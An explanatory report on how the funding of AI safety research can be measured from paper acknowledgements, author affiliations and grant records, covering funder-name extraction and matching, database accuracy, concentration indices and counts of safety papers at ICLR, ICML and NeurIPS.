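# Measuring who funds and steers AI safety research from acknowledgements, affiliations and grant records

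## Funding records and the questions they can answer

AI safety research is meant to prevent harm from advanced AI systems. Part of it, alignment research, is meant to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. AI companies, philanthropists, governments and universities pay for this work, and some of the companies sell the systems that the researchers study. Studies of how much each funder pays, and whether the money affects what researchers work on, have to start from public records.

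Three kinds of record are in common use. A *funding acknowledgement* is the passage in a paper where the authors name who paid for the work or otherwise supported it, without giving amounts. An *affiliation* is the employer or host institution that an author lists on the paper, and it does not identify a project. A *grant record* is an entry published by a funder or public registry with the recipient, amount, date and purpose of an award, but not the papers that resulted from it.

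### The payers

AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind fund safety research mainly by employing researchers and giving them computing power. The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from the public grantmaking platform Manifund, estimates that Coefficient gave $409 million in 2025 and that Longview Philanthropy, the next largest, gave $60 million. Both figures are rough, and $85 million of Coefficient's total comes from its fund for global catastrophic risks. Governments also run funding programmes. Two US research funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, jointly run AI Forge, which offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work. Universities pay salaries and overheads from their own budgets and rarely publish that spending by project.

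These payers also fund research through one another. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Manifund found no published figure for each backer's contribution. Authors who thank the Alignment Project credit a government for support that came partly from companies. This is *pass-through funding*, money that reaches a researcher through an intermediary, so the paper may name the intermediary and not the original source. Pass-through funding can also inflate totals, because adding up the giving of both the source and the intermediary may count some money twice. For example, Coefficient Giving made a three-year grant of $25.6 million in 2025 to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that has made more than 1,200 small grants of its own.

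### What each record contains

Acknowledgements come closest to linking money with research. In *Funding Data from Publication Acknowledgements*, Grassano, Rotolo and colleagues (2016) examined this link by reading 7,510 cancer papers from 2011 with at least one author in the UK. Of these, 52% named a funder, and 64% of those named two or more. Authors rarely stated which funder had paid which author, or how much. For example, the US National Institutes of Health appeared in about one paper in nine, and Grassano and colleagues could only suppose that most of this money had gone to the UK authors' foreign collaborators.

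Authors usually don't acknowledge their own employers or the bodies that fund universities' general budgets. The UK's Higher Education Funding Council, for example, appeared in about 0.4% of the cancer papers. A blank acknowledgement is therefore hard to interpret. *Who is Funding Indian Research?* (2024), which uses the commercial paper index Web of Science, does not count such a paper as funded, even if somebody did pay for it. Grassano and colleagues contacted some authors whose papers had no acknowledgement section. Of the 49 who replied, 61% reported a contribution from their employer and 18% an outside funder; the rest had needed no funding. From this and a similar survey, they estimated that less than 3% of all the papers in their set had outside funding but acknowledged none of it. The replies were few, and biomedical authors acknowledge funders more often than most, so the estimate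 may not apply to AI, where undisclosed ties are a separate problem.

Some researchers fill the gap with affiliations. Of thirty earlier studies that Grassano and colleagues reviewed, eight added authors' employers to the list of funders, and the other 22 used only the acknowledgements. The choice matters a good deal for AI because a company pays for *in-house research* through its own staff's salaries and computing, with no grant and often no acknowledgement. Of the three records, only affiliations regularly show such work, and only if the company lets its staff publish. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that technology companies have large internal research teams with no obligation to share their results.

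Grant records are the main source for the amounts funders give. They don't show which papers, if any, resulted from a grant, which may pay for a course, an office or a conference and never lead to a paper. The records are also incomplete. Coefficient Giving announced a $160 million grant in July 2026, but Manifund could not find it in Coefficient's public database.

### An invented paper

A hypothetical paper on detecting deception by language models has two authors. The first is a doctoral student whose university pays her salary. During the project she also held a three-month fellowship worth $15,000 from a nonprofit training programme. A foundation had given her laboratory $300,000 for two years of AI safety research, and it also covers most of the nonprofit's costs. Her co-author works at an AI company, which paid his salary and let them both use its models for free, which saved them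 perhaps $20,000. In the acknowledgements they thank the nonprofit and the foundation for funding, and the company for model access.

| Support for the invented paper | Acknowledgement | Affiliation | Grant record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's university salary | Nothing | University's name, no amount | Nothing |
| Co-author's company salary | Nothing | Company's name, no amount | Nothing |
| Fellowship | Nonprofit's name, no amount | Nothing, unless she lists the nonprofit as a host | Foundation's grant to the nonprofit, probably without her name |
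| Foundation grant | Foundation's name, no amount | Nothing | $300,000, with recipient, date and purpose, but no list of papers |
| Free model access | Thanks to the company, no value | Nothing about access, only the co-author's job | Nothing, unless the company publishes such gifts |

Even with all three records, a reader could not work out what the paper cost or what share of that cost the company bore. The $300,000 is an exact figure, but it also paid for the laboratory's other papers. Whether the company counts as a funder depends on the coding rules. Grassano and colleagues excluded in-kind donations and did not infer funding from an author's job, so they would record no company funding for this paper, whereas the eight studies that also counted employers as funders would record some.

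The same example illustrates the two standard measures of accuracy. *Recall* is the share of real funders or ties that a method finds. *Precision* is the share of the funders or ties it reports that are real. The invented paper has four payers: the university, the nonprofit, the foundation and the company. Suppose a program scans the acknowledgements and returns the nonprofit, the foundation and a science agency that the student mentioned only because it had paid for her earlier work. Two of the three funded the paper, so precision is 2/3. The program found two of the four payers, so recall is 1/2. But if the standard is the list of organisations that the authors thanked for funding, recall is 2/2.

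Researchers who test funding databases generally judge them against what authors wrote in their papers. Dalsgaard, Silva and Ai (2026), in *Linking Global Science Funding to Research Publications*, checked 250 papers by hand against a cleaned version of Web of Science's funding data and found a recall of 73% and a precision of 96%. The missing 27% are funders that authors had named. Employers whom nobody thanked were not counted, so recall over all payers must be lower. Recall also depends on whether one counts funders or papers. Grassano and colleagues counted papers, and found that Web of Science listed at least one funder for 93% of those that named any. Yet in 32% of the papers with funding data in both sources, the number of funders in Web of Science differed from the number they had found by reading.

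### Four questions

Discussions of research funding often conflate four questions: who funds the research, how concentrated the funding is, whether topics differ by funder, and whether funding changes topics. A good answer to one may not help answer another.

Acknowledgements, affiliations and grant records all provide evidence about who pays for safety research, but they can rank funders differently. A company with fifty published safety researchers and no grant programme would rank high in a count of affiliations but be missing from every grant database. A foundation that pays for training and office space would rank high in grant databases but be missing from the affiliation count.

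*Concentration* is the degree to which a few funders account for most of the money or most of the credited papers. Measuring it by money requires grant records, while acknowledgements are enough to measure it by papers, though a credit for a $5,000 travel award then counts as much as a credit for a laboratory's whole budget. Dalsgaard and colleagues found that, across all of science, 1,311 funders cover 80% of the papers in their funding data.

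To compare topics by funder or employer, a researcher needs to know what each paper is about as well as who paid for it. Grassano and colleagues did this for four British funders of cancer research. About 15% of the cancer papers that credited the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council were about chest tumours, compared with less than 10% for each of the other three funders. The portfolios differ, but nobody can tell from these figures whether the council's money drew anyone towards chest tumours.

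Whether payment changes topics is harder to establish, because selection and steering can leave the same pattern in the records. In *selection*, a funder backs people who already do what it wants. In *steering*, money changes what people do. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes a case of selection in cardiology. Around 1980, researchers disagreed about how to test drugs against irregular heartbeat. A group at Harvard used death as the outcome, which takes years to measure. Joel Morganroth and others measured whether a drug suppressed the irregular beats, which takes days or weeks. Drug companies funded the researchers who used the quick method, including Morganroth, whose views were the same before and after the funding. When another of these researchers, the cardiologist Winkle, found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous tests, the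 companies cancelled his contracts. The quick method became the default even among researchers without industry funding, until a randomised trial showed in 1989 that the drugs sharply raised the risk of death.

Funding can bias a field without influencing any researcher, even unconsciously, as Holman and Bruner showed with a simulation. Twenty simulated researchers choose between a better and a worse treatment, using different methods, some of which make the worse treatment look good. A company funds the researchers whose methods favour its product. The money lets them run more experiments, and newcomers tend to copy the methods of the most productive researchers. No researcher changes method because of being paid. Even so, the more the company spends, the less often the community settles on the better treatment. The effect disappears if everyone starts with the same method, because the company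 then can't select researchers by method.

Selection can therefore shift a field's *research agenda*, its choice of questions and methods, even if no individual researcher changes their work. Anyone asking whether money changed the topics has to specify whether they mean the field's topics or a person's. To detect steering, one would want to compare researchers' work before and after they were funded, and against that of similar applicants who got no funding. Dated papers with acknowledgements and affiliations can show part of this history. Grant records usually omit rejected applicants, though applicants on Manifund's platform post their proposals publicly.

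### Two measures of concentration

The *Herfindahl-Hirschman index* (HHI) is the sum of the squared shares of all funders:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

It equals 1 for a single funder and comes close to 0 for many small ones. Suppose four funders give $70 million, $15 million, $10 million and $5 million. Then

HHI = 0.70² + 0.15² + 0.10² + 0.05² = 0.525

The U.S. Department of Justice, in *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024), squares percentages instead of fractions, which would make this value 5,250 out of 10,000. It treats a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. That threshold is meant for merger control and is a poor guide to research funding, because even five funders of equal size would exceed it, at 2,000.

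The *Gini coefficient* measures inequality, from 0 when all funders give the same to 1 when one gives everything. *How Does National Scientific Funding Support Emerging Interdisciplinary Research*, a comparison of American and Chinese grants for big-data research, uses a normalised version. With the amounts x₁ to xₙ in order from smallest to largest,

G = Σ (2i − n − 1) xᵢ / [(n − 1) Σ xᵢ]

For the four funders, this is (−3 × 5 − 1 × 10 + 1 × 15 + 3 × 70) / (3 × 100) = 200/300, or 0.67.

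The two measures can move in opposite directions. Adding six funders that give $0.5 million each lowers the HHI slightly, to about 0.50, but raises the Gini coefficient sharply, to 0.85, although total funding grows by only 3%. A database that lists tiny donors will therefore show more inequality than one that omits them. Real data can also combine a low HHI with a high Gini coefficient, as Lawson McLean, Kahr and Senft (2026) found for grant recipients in *National Institutes of Health funding to neurosurgery departments, FY2015–FY2025*. The HHI stayed between 408 and 651 out of 10,000 because no department dominated, while the Gini coefficient was between 0.54 and 0.58 because the departments' shares were very unequal.

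Missing funders also distort the HHI. Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2008) applied the index to citations in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*. They call it highly sensitive to the number of competing units and note that papers without citations drop out of it. A funder with no recorded spending drops out in the same way. If the $70 million in the example were a company's in-house research, grant records would cover only the other three funders, and the HHI would be 0.39 instead of 0.525.

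### Where the field ends

All these counts depend on a *corpus*, the set of papers that a study counts, and AI safety has no fixed boundary to determine which papers belong in it. Even in medicine, where the US National Library of Medicine assigns papers subject headings from an official vocabulary, the boundaries of a field are uncertain. Grassano and colleagues took every paper under the heading for tumours and still missed work that some funders would regard as cancer research, such as studies of blood-vessel growth in healthy tissue. Lawson McLean and colleagues found that by 2023 a search by subject heading returned less than half as many neurosurgery papers as a search that added keywords.

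AI safety has no comparable vocabulary, so each research team makes its own rule for which papers to include: a list of keywords, a list of organisations, the proceedings of certain conferences, or a classifier that sorts abstracts. A team that starts from a list of known safety organisations will tend to find those organisations' funders, which is partly circular. Including all work on robustness or fairness brings in more government agencies and ordinary university departments. The choice of corpus can also change the apparent ranking of the field's leading institutions.

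Funding totals depend just as much on how AI safety is defined. Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, to give $250 million in 2026 through a programme for "AI resilience". The programme covers the safety of AI models, but also defences against biological and cyber threats and the effects of AI on young people. The foundation had published no list of these grants by November 2026, so nobody outside it can yet work out how much of the $250 million would count under a narrower definition of AI safety.

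## How funder names are extracted from papers, and how accurately

Researchers count funders across thousands of papers by turning acknowledgements into a table with one row for each pairing of paper and funder. They find the passage about funding, extract the names and grant numbers, merge variants of a name, match each name to an organisation, and classify the organisation as a company, a philanthropic funder or a government body. Each of these five steps loses some funders and can add false ones.

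AI safety papers may thank the same philanthropic funder as "Open Phil", "Open Philanthropy", "Coefficient Giving" or "Good Ventures". Open Phil is short for Open Philanthropy, the old name of Coefficient Giving. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, which pays for many of the grants that Coefficient recommends. A program that counts each name separately will report four medium-sized funders instead of one large one.

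### Finding the statement and the names in it

Funding information can appear almost anywhere in a paper. In their set of cancer papers, Grassano and colleagues found funders named in acknowledgements, funding sections, footnotes and conflict-of-interest statements. One paper credited only public bodies in its acknowledgements, but a disclosure statement further down named OncoTherapy Science as the company that had funded the research. A program that read only the acknowledgements would have recorded the paper as publicly funded.

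Language models can now find the funding statements in preprints, the versions of papers that authors post online themselves. COMET, a group that builds tools for research metadata, has released an open model called *ModernBERT-base Span-Head* that marks where a funding statement begins and ends, or reports that there is none. COMET trained it on 2,384 papers from arXiv, a preprint server that AI researchers use heavily; 59% of these papers had a funding statement. On 597 other arXiv papers, the model detected 95% of the statements, and 99% of the papers it flagged had one. Larger language models produced the reference answers, so these scores measure agreement with those models more than with human readers. A second COMET model, *Qwen3-4B Funding-Statement Cleaning LoRA*, then tidies the extracted text.

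The detector's most common error is picking only one sentence when several authors thank their own funders in separate sentences. Reading only the end of each paper reduces processing but, according to COMET, lowers recall by a few percentage points. The loss is probably larger in machine learning, where long appendices often follow the acknowledgements.

The next program extracts funder names and grant numbers from the statement. A few years ago this step was fairly unreliable. The best tagger in *Embedding models for supervised automatic extraction* (Smirnova, 2023) had an accuracy of 79%. *Funding Sources and Values of NLP Research*, a Stanford course project by Raman, Sarin and Wei, reached 95% accuracy by prompting a general language model to identify who funded papers on language processing. A newer COMET model found 90% of the funder names in 300 arXiv funding statements, and 89% of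 the names it returned were correct. It did about as well on grant numbers.

Grant numbers are valuable because they connect a paper with an amount of money. OpenAlex's *Who funded this dataset?* gives an example from biology. A database of mammal species listed a grant number, entered by hand, from the US National Science Foundation. OpenAlex, an open index of research, already held the foundation's grant records, so it could add the project's title, its lead researcher and the sum of $1,130,504. This link is unavailable if a foundation doesn't number its grants publicly.

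Some errors come from ambiguous wording in acknowledgements rather than from the software. Authors use the word "support" for money, equipment, data and encouragement. Grassano and colleagues counted an organisation as a funder only if the text made it fairly clear that the support was financial. Under that rule, they would not count Anthropic as a funder if a paper said only "we thank Anthropic for its support", even if Anthropic had funded the work.

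### Linking the variants of a name

Dalsgaard and colleagues tried to link the 7.4 million different funder names they found across all of Web of Science. Their program converted the names to lower case and recorded any abbreviation given in brackets, such as "(NSF)". It then grouped names that were at least 95% similar, using MinHash, a fast way to estimate how many short fragments two strings share. This threshold joins only nearly identical names. With three-letter fragments, for example, "Open Phil" and "Open Philanthropy" are 47% similar, and the misspelling "Open Philantropy" is 71% similar to the correct name.

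The program then compared each group with a reference list of organisations. Dalsgaard and colleagues compiled the list from OpenAlex and the Research Organization Registry (ROR), which gives every organisation a permanent identifier. The program looked first for an exact match with a known name or alternative name, then for a name that contained the other, and finally for matching abbreviations. It accepted a contained name only if it was at least half as long as the name containing it. "Open Phil" would just qualify as a match for "Open Philanthropy", with 9 characters out of 17.

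Comparing spellings cannot link either of these names to Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures. That requires a list of alternative names, and such lists go out of date. The OpenAlex names in Dalsgaard and colleagues' reference list date from 29 September 2025, so they cannot include "Coefficient Giving", which the organisation adopted as its name that November.

Many strings still had no match. Dalsgaard and colleagues checked those that occurred more than 1,000 times by hand. For strings with 100 to 1,000 occurrences, they used a model that picks organisation names out of longer text, then ran the matching rules again. They ran a final similarity search, with a threshold of 90%, on the rest. They also tried using large language models to judge the matches, but the models tended to conflate organisations or be confidently wrong.

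About 2 million of the 7.4 million strings were matched to a known name. These cover 72% of the credits in Web of Science, where a credit is one paper naming one funder. Only about 4% of the matched strings were identical to the known name. More than half matched because one name began or ended with the other, which suggests that the results depend heavily on such rules.

Crossref, the registry to which publishers send data about their papers, has built a more cautious program, described in *Matching funders in scholarly metadata*. The program retrieves 15 to 20 similar names from ROR and discards those that are very short or generic, such as "Department of Education". It scores the rest for similarity and checks that the country fits. If no candidate is good enough, it returns no match. On 3,505 names that Crossref had labelled by hand, 99% of the matches were correct or acceptably close.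 Recall was 81% when common names counted for more, and 64% when every name counted equally.

Whether to merge Good Ventures with Coefficient Giving depends on what is being measured. Merging them makes sense for measuring which organisation chooses the research, but tracing whose money it is requires keeping them apart and finding out which of Coefficient's grants came from other donors. The same choice arises with companies, since a paper may name Google, Google DeepMind or a particular Google programme. Grassano and colleagues usually counted the highest level of an organisation, such as a ministry instead of the agency within it.

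### Classing the funders

After matching, a program can look up what kind of organisation each funder is. Invest in Open Infrastructure's *Data on Datasets*, which counts datasets with US federal funding, used a program that follows each funder's chain of parent organisations in ROR and classes the funder as federal if the chain ends at the US government.

This works for ministries and agencies but not for mixed bodies, and AI safety has several. The Alignment Project would count as British government funding despite its corporate backers, and the OpenAI Foundation would count as philanthropic despite its stake in OpenAI. Reclassifying one such body can change the totals of both classes, so it is safer to report mixed bodies separately.

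Errors also build up from step to step. Suppose that a program finds 95% of the funding statements, pulls out 90% of the names in them and matches 81% of those names, as the COMET and Crossref programs did in their own tests. It will recover

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.81 = 0.69

of the funders that authors named. With Crossref's lower figure of 64%, which gives rare names equal weight, the result is 0.55. These are rough numbers, because the rates come from different test sets and the multiplication assumes that the errors are independent. Still, three programs that each look fairly accurate may together lose a third of the funders or more.

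### Databases since 2008

Most researchers take funding data from a database instead of running these steps themselves. Before such databases existed, they collected the data by reading papers. *Characterization, description, and considerations for the use of funding acknowledgement data* (Paul-Hus, Desrochers and Costas, 2016) traces the practice to 1970, when Crawford and Biderman studied the first footnotes of more than 3,400 sociology papers. Web of Science began to index acknowledgements in August 2008, and its competitor Scopus added funding information in July 2013.

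Web of Science's early coverage of funding acknowledgements was uneven. It processed only acknowledgements written in English, whatever the language of the paper. In its science index, it covered articles and reviews but not editorials or letters. Until 2015, it did not cover papers that appeared only in its social science index, so a comparison of social science funding in 2014 and 2015 would mostly reflect the change in indexing policy.

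Liu, Tang and Hu (2020) report in *Funding information in Web of Science* that, from 2016, Web of Science filled some blank records with funder names and grant numbers from MEDLINE, an index of medical papers, and researchfish, a service through which researchers report their results to funders. As a result, about 848,000 records from 2000 to 2018 have a funder or a grant number but no acknowledgement text. A search of the text alone will miss these records, and some entries contain funding information that the authors did not write in the paper.

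Changes in how authors acknowledge funding and how databases index it make trends over time hard to interpret. Miao, Larivière and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation and interdependence in global science funding*, found that the share of Web of Science papers with a funding acknowledgement rose from 47.7% in 2009 to 65.1% in 2018. This rise alone doesn't show whether more papers had funding, more authors named it, or the index captured it more often.

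### Recall per paper and per funder

Grassano and colleagues measured the recall of Web of Science at 93%, while Dalsgaard and colleagues measured it at 73%. The figures differ largely because Grassano and colleagues counted papers rather than funders, so a paper with five funders counted as a success even if Web of Science listed only one of them.

Web of Science also listed funders for 212 papers in which Grassano and colleagues found none. In one case, the authors stated that their study was not funded, then listed organisations that had paid for other work at their institutions. Web of Science recorded all those organisations as funders of the paper. PubMed, the US government's free medical index, had few such errors but had funding data for only 42% of the funded papers. It listed 17 different funders, compared with 2,549 in the hand count.

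Dalsgaard and colleagues checked 250 papers and counted individual funders. They also tested OpenAlex and Dimensions, a commercial database that combines papers with grants, on 100 papers each.

| Database | Funders found (recall) | Reported funders that were right (precision) | Papers with at least one funder found | Papers with all funders found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Science | 73% | 96% | 98% | 54% |
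| OpenAlex | 64% | 95% | 95% | 42% |
| Dimensions | 60% | 86% | 96% | 48% |

All three databases score very well on the measure in the fourth column, which is the closest to Grassano and colleagues' 93%. But Web of Science had the complete list of funders for only about half of the papers, and the other two had it for less than half. The measures differ because a database can find some of a paper's funders and miss others. For example, if ten papers name three funders each, and a database misses all the funders of one paper and one funder in each of five others, it has found 22 of the 30 funders, or 73%. It has some funding data for nine of the ten papers and a complete list for four.

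Dalsgaard and colleagues' figure for Web of Science also includes losses from their own matching, which did not affect the 93% figure. The samples are also small. With 100 papers, a share near 45% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the difference between OpenAlex (42%) and Dimensions (48%) could easily be chance.

Recall is lower for papers with many funders. Web of Science's recall rose from 73% to 78% when Dalsgaard and colleagues calculated it for each paper and then averaged over papers, which gives a paper with twenty funders the same weight as a paper with one. Missed funders are a particular problem for studies of co-funding, such as how often companies and philanthropic funders support the same paper. If a database finds each funder with a probability of 73%, independently of the others, it will find both members of a pair only 53% of the time.

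Combining databases helps somewhat, because each has funders that the other lacks. Dalsgaard and colleagues compared about 2 million papers that were in both Web of Science and OpenAlex. The two databases shared at least one funder for 89% of the papers. Web of Science listed all of OpenAlex's funders for 80% of the papers, while OpenAlex listed all of Web of Science's for 66%. Agreement between the databases is still weak evidence of completeness, because both may miss the same small foundation.

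### How matching can inflate concentration

Most unmatched names are rare. In Dalsgaard and colleagues' data, the failure rate rises steeply as names become less common.

| Occurrences of the string | Number of strings | Share without a match |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | 2,901 | 0.1% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 24,001 | 20.5% |
| 10 to 100 | 263,449 | 57.9% |
| Fewer than 10 | 7,108,735 | 73.5% |

Losing small funders makes the large ones look more dominant. Suppose that one large funder has 50 credits and fifty small funders have one credit each, so the large funder's true share is 50%. If the rates in the top and bottom rows applied to credits, the large funder would keep 49.95 credits and the small ones 13.25 in total. The large funder's apparent share would be

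49.95 / (49.95 + 13.25) = 0.79

or 79%. The HHI would rise from about 0.26 to about 0.63, although nobody's funding had changed.

The 79% is only an illustration, because the failure rates are per string rather than per credit. Rare strings also include misspellings and odd variants of large funders' names, so some of the lost credits belong to large funders. A milder version of the calculation uses the 28% of credits that Dalsgaard and colleagues could not match. If all 28 missing credits in the example came from small funders, the large funder would have 50 of the remaining 72, or 69%.

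Small funders do pose a problem, however. In the cancer papers that Grassano and colleagues studied, 1,921 of the 2,549 funders appeared in only one paper. The rule for ambiguous names adds to the bias against small funders. When a name could refer to several organisations, Dalsgaard and colleagues' program gives priority to one in an author's country. If that doesn't settle it, the program picks the one that appears most often in OpenAlex, which is usually the largest.

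Unlinked name variants, by contrast, make funding look less concentrated than it is. A funder with 40% of all credits adds 0.40² = 0.16 to the HHI, but if those credits are split evenly among four unlinked names, they add only 4 × 0.10² = 0.04. A study that fails to link Open Phil with Coefficient Giving could therefore understate concentration, while the loss of small donors overstates it, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

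Matching fails more often for funder names that are rare in the whole database, and a foundation that dominates AI safety may still be rare in science as a whole. The names of national science agencies almost always have a match, while a specialist foundation's name may not. Counts from general databases could therefore overstate the government share of AI safety funding relative to the philanthropic share. A study limited to AI safety can avoid much of this error because it will have few enough names for one person to check by hand.

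### Papers outside journals

AI safety researchers publish much of their work on arXiv, at conferences and on internet forums, which databases cover less well than journals. The best recent evidence on how often databases record funding comes from *Funding metadata in OpenAlex* (Kramer and de Jonge, 2026). It examined 5,004 papers known to have been funded by the Dutch Research Council, so any record without funding data was an error. In February 2026 OpenAlex had funding data for 78.0% of them, about the same as Scopus (78.1%) and slightly less than Dimensions (81.1%) and Web of Science (83.1%). *Open funding metadata* (Kramer, 2026) found that OpenAIRE, an open European database, had funding data for 61.0% of the same papers.

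These figures again count papers with any funding data, so they can overstate how often the funder is correctly identified. In Kramer and de Jonge's earlier test, in 2022, Crossref had some funding information for 67% of the papers, but it correctly named the Dutch Research Council for only 53% and had the right identifier for 45%.

Much of OpenAlex's recent progress comes from text mining, in which a program extracts the acknowledgement from the full paper. Text mining was the only source of funding data for 667 of the Dutch papers. OpenAlex had mined 78% of the Dutch papers that were free on a publisher's website, but 7% of those that were free only through a repository and none of those behind a paywall.

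An arXiv preprint is a repository copy, so if the Dutch pattern holds for AI safety, OpenAlex will have processed the acknowledgements of very few papers that exist only on arXiv. Coverage may be better for conference papers that the organisers publish on their own website. The 7% figure comes from Dutch-funded research in all fields, and it was measured before OpenAlex had finished processing papers. OpenAlex said in January 2026 that it still had tens of millions of PDFs to process, so its coverage of arXiv may have improved since.

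OpenAlex also takes grant records directly from funders, but this mainly helps with government money. OpenAlex's *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026) reports more than 30 such funders, and those it names are all public agencies except Wellcome and Gates, two large philanthropic funders. An arXiv paper with a US National Science Foundation grant therefore has two chances of having its funding recorded correctly, while one with a grant from a small AI safety funder may have none.

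Forum posts are harder still, because they have no standard place for acknowledgements. Datasets have the same problem. OpenAlex lists both a funder and a grant number for only 1% of datasets published since 2015, compared with about 15% of journal articles published in 2025. Better text mining would not help with datasets, because they have no text from which to extract funder names.

It helps to collect funder names through a form when authors upload their work. At OSTI, the repository of the US Department of Energy, 57% of datasets name a funder, mostly because the national laboratories' systems fill in the field automatically. At Zenodo, a general repository where the field is optional, the figure is about 8%. bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology, added funder fields to its submission form (bioRxiv, 2025). A year later, it announced that authors could also add funders they had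 left out (*Updating funder information on preprints*, 2026). Such omissions happen in large projects where the person submitting the paper doesn't know all the sources of money.

Until AI researchers routinely fill in such forms, the most promising approach for arXiv is to run the extraction on the papers themselves, as COMET has done for funding statements and, on a larger scale, for authors' affiliations. This avoids the gaps in the databases but introduces model errors, which are easier to check on a sample.

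### Disclosure at NeurIPS

Extraction can only recover what authors write, which depends partly on the venue's rules. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, requires a funding statement in every accepted paper. Under its *Funding Transparency Statement*, authors must disclose two kinds of financial tie covering the 36 months before submission. The first is third-party funding or support for the work itself, including staff, data, computing hardware and cloud services. The second is any financial relationship outside the work that others might think had influenced the paper, such as part-time jobs, lecture fees or advisory board seats.

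NeurIPS uses a broader definition of a funder than usual. A company that donates graphics processors has to appear in a NeurIPS paper's funding statement, while Grassano and colleagues would have excluded it. NeurIPS papers may therefore show more corporate support than journal papers even if both receive the same help from companies.

The rule can also cause software to misidentify funders. An author may write that a foundation paid for the project and that she also received consulting fees from an AI company. Only the foundation funded the paper, but a program that collects every organisation near the word "funding" will list both as funders. Web of Science made this mistake with the unfunded cancer study. The consulting fees are useful for research on conflicts of interest, so the best solution is to record the two kinds of tie in separate columns.

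Authors don't have to declare their primary employer as a competing interest if they list it as their affiliation. A paper written entirely by staff of an AI company can therefore comply with the rule without naming the company in its funding statement.

Authors add the funding statement to the final version, after NeurIPS has accepted the paper. If they posted the paper on arXiv at submission and never updated it, the arXiv copy may lack the statement, so researchers should extract funders from the conference version where there is one. NeurIPS doesn't count acknowledgements towards its nine-page limit for submissions, so authors don't need to leave anything out to save space.

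## What acknowledgements show about AI and AI safety papers

A public dataset released in 2026 uses keyword search and language models to identify the organisations behind AI safety papers. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted between 2019 and 2026 by three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Only NeurIPS had not yet held its 2026 meeting when the papers were counted.

### Safety papers at three conferences

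The language model DeepSeek V4 Flash used each paper's title and abstract to put it in one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The safety class covers work on the risks of the most advanced models and on misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their designers did not intend. It normally excludes papers about reducing factual errors or racial bias. The model put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class.

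| Conference year | Papers classed as safety | Share of all accepted papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

Three-quarters of the safety papers date from 2025 or 2026, so totals for the whole period mostly describe those two years.

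Four subfields make up 73% of the safety papers. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has 657 papers, and alignment training has 457. Adversarial robustness, or resistance to inputs designed to cause errors, has 298, and red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, has 286. Only nine papers are about control, the attempt to prevent harm from AI systems that may be misaligned. The dataset leaves out research that appeared only in workshops, preprints, reports or blog posts.

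To find the organisations behind the safety papers, the compilers searched each paper's first page and the first part of its acknowledgements for names on their own list of safety organisations, programmes and funders. A language model then checked each hit and recorded it as an affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention. This check removes false hits, but the search still misses any funder that wasn't on the list or was named only later in the acknowledgements. The compilers estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, but there is no equivalent estimate for funders.

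### Credits to philanthropic funders

Of the roughly 2,300 safety papers with available full text, about 600 had a verified link to an organisation on the list. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was credited in 120 papers, far more than any other philanthropic funder. That is about 5% of the papers with full text, or about 20% of those with a verified link. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants to individuals, was credited in 10, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about AI risk and also makes grants, in 8.

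| Denominator | Size | Open Philanthropy's share |
|---|---|---|
| All safety papers | 2,328 | 5% |
| Papers with a link to a listed organisation | About 600 | 20% |
| Credits to the three funders | 138 | 87% |

The 5% figure is the easiest to interpret because it is the share of safety papers at these conferences that acknowledge Open Philanthropy. It is probably somewhat low, because the search missed some acknowledgements and may have missed some of the funder's other names. The 20% figure depends on which organisations the compilers put on their list. Adding a university with many safety papers would lower it, even if no funding changed.

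The 87% figure is Open Philanthropy's share of credits among three philanthropic funders, and leaves out governments and companies. The HHI also depends on which funders are counted. It is 0.76 for these 138 credits, which looks extremely concentrated, but if the same papers also carried 700 credits to seven science agencies, 100 each, the HHI over all 838 credits would be 0.12.

The list of funders probably leaves out most of the large science agencies. Gnewuch and Ruas, whose study of AI funding in general is described below, found that about 36% of ICLR and ICML papers from 2018 to 2022 credited a public or non-profit funder. If safety papers resemble these, a list that included the general science agencies would link well over a third of them to a funder. The dataset links only 26% to any listed organisation, even counting links through authors' employers. A safety paper funded only by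 the US National Science Foundation would therefore probably count as unlinked. At the 36% rate, about 830 of the 2,300 safety papers would credit a public or non-profit funder, and Open Philanthropy's 120 would be about one in seven of these.

### From credits to money

The three percentages count every credit equally, whatever the size of the grant, so they don't measure Open Philanthropy's share of the field's money. Suppose one funder gives $5 million to a laboratory that publishes ten papers, and another gives $10,000 each to 100 researchers who publish one paper each. The second funder would have 91% of the credits but would have provided only 17% of the money.

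A single paper can raise the same problem. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), a study of how scientists adopt AI models, names three funders: Microsoft, "Open Philanthropy/Good Ventures" and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. The authors also thank OpenAI for research credits, a student research programme at MIT, and two computing centres. They give no amounts, so Open Philanthropy would be counted once for this paper whether it had paid 5% of the cost or 90%.

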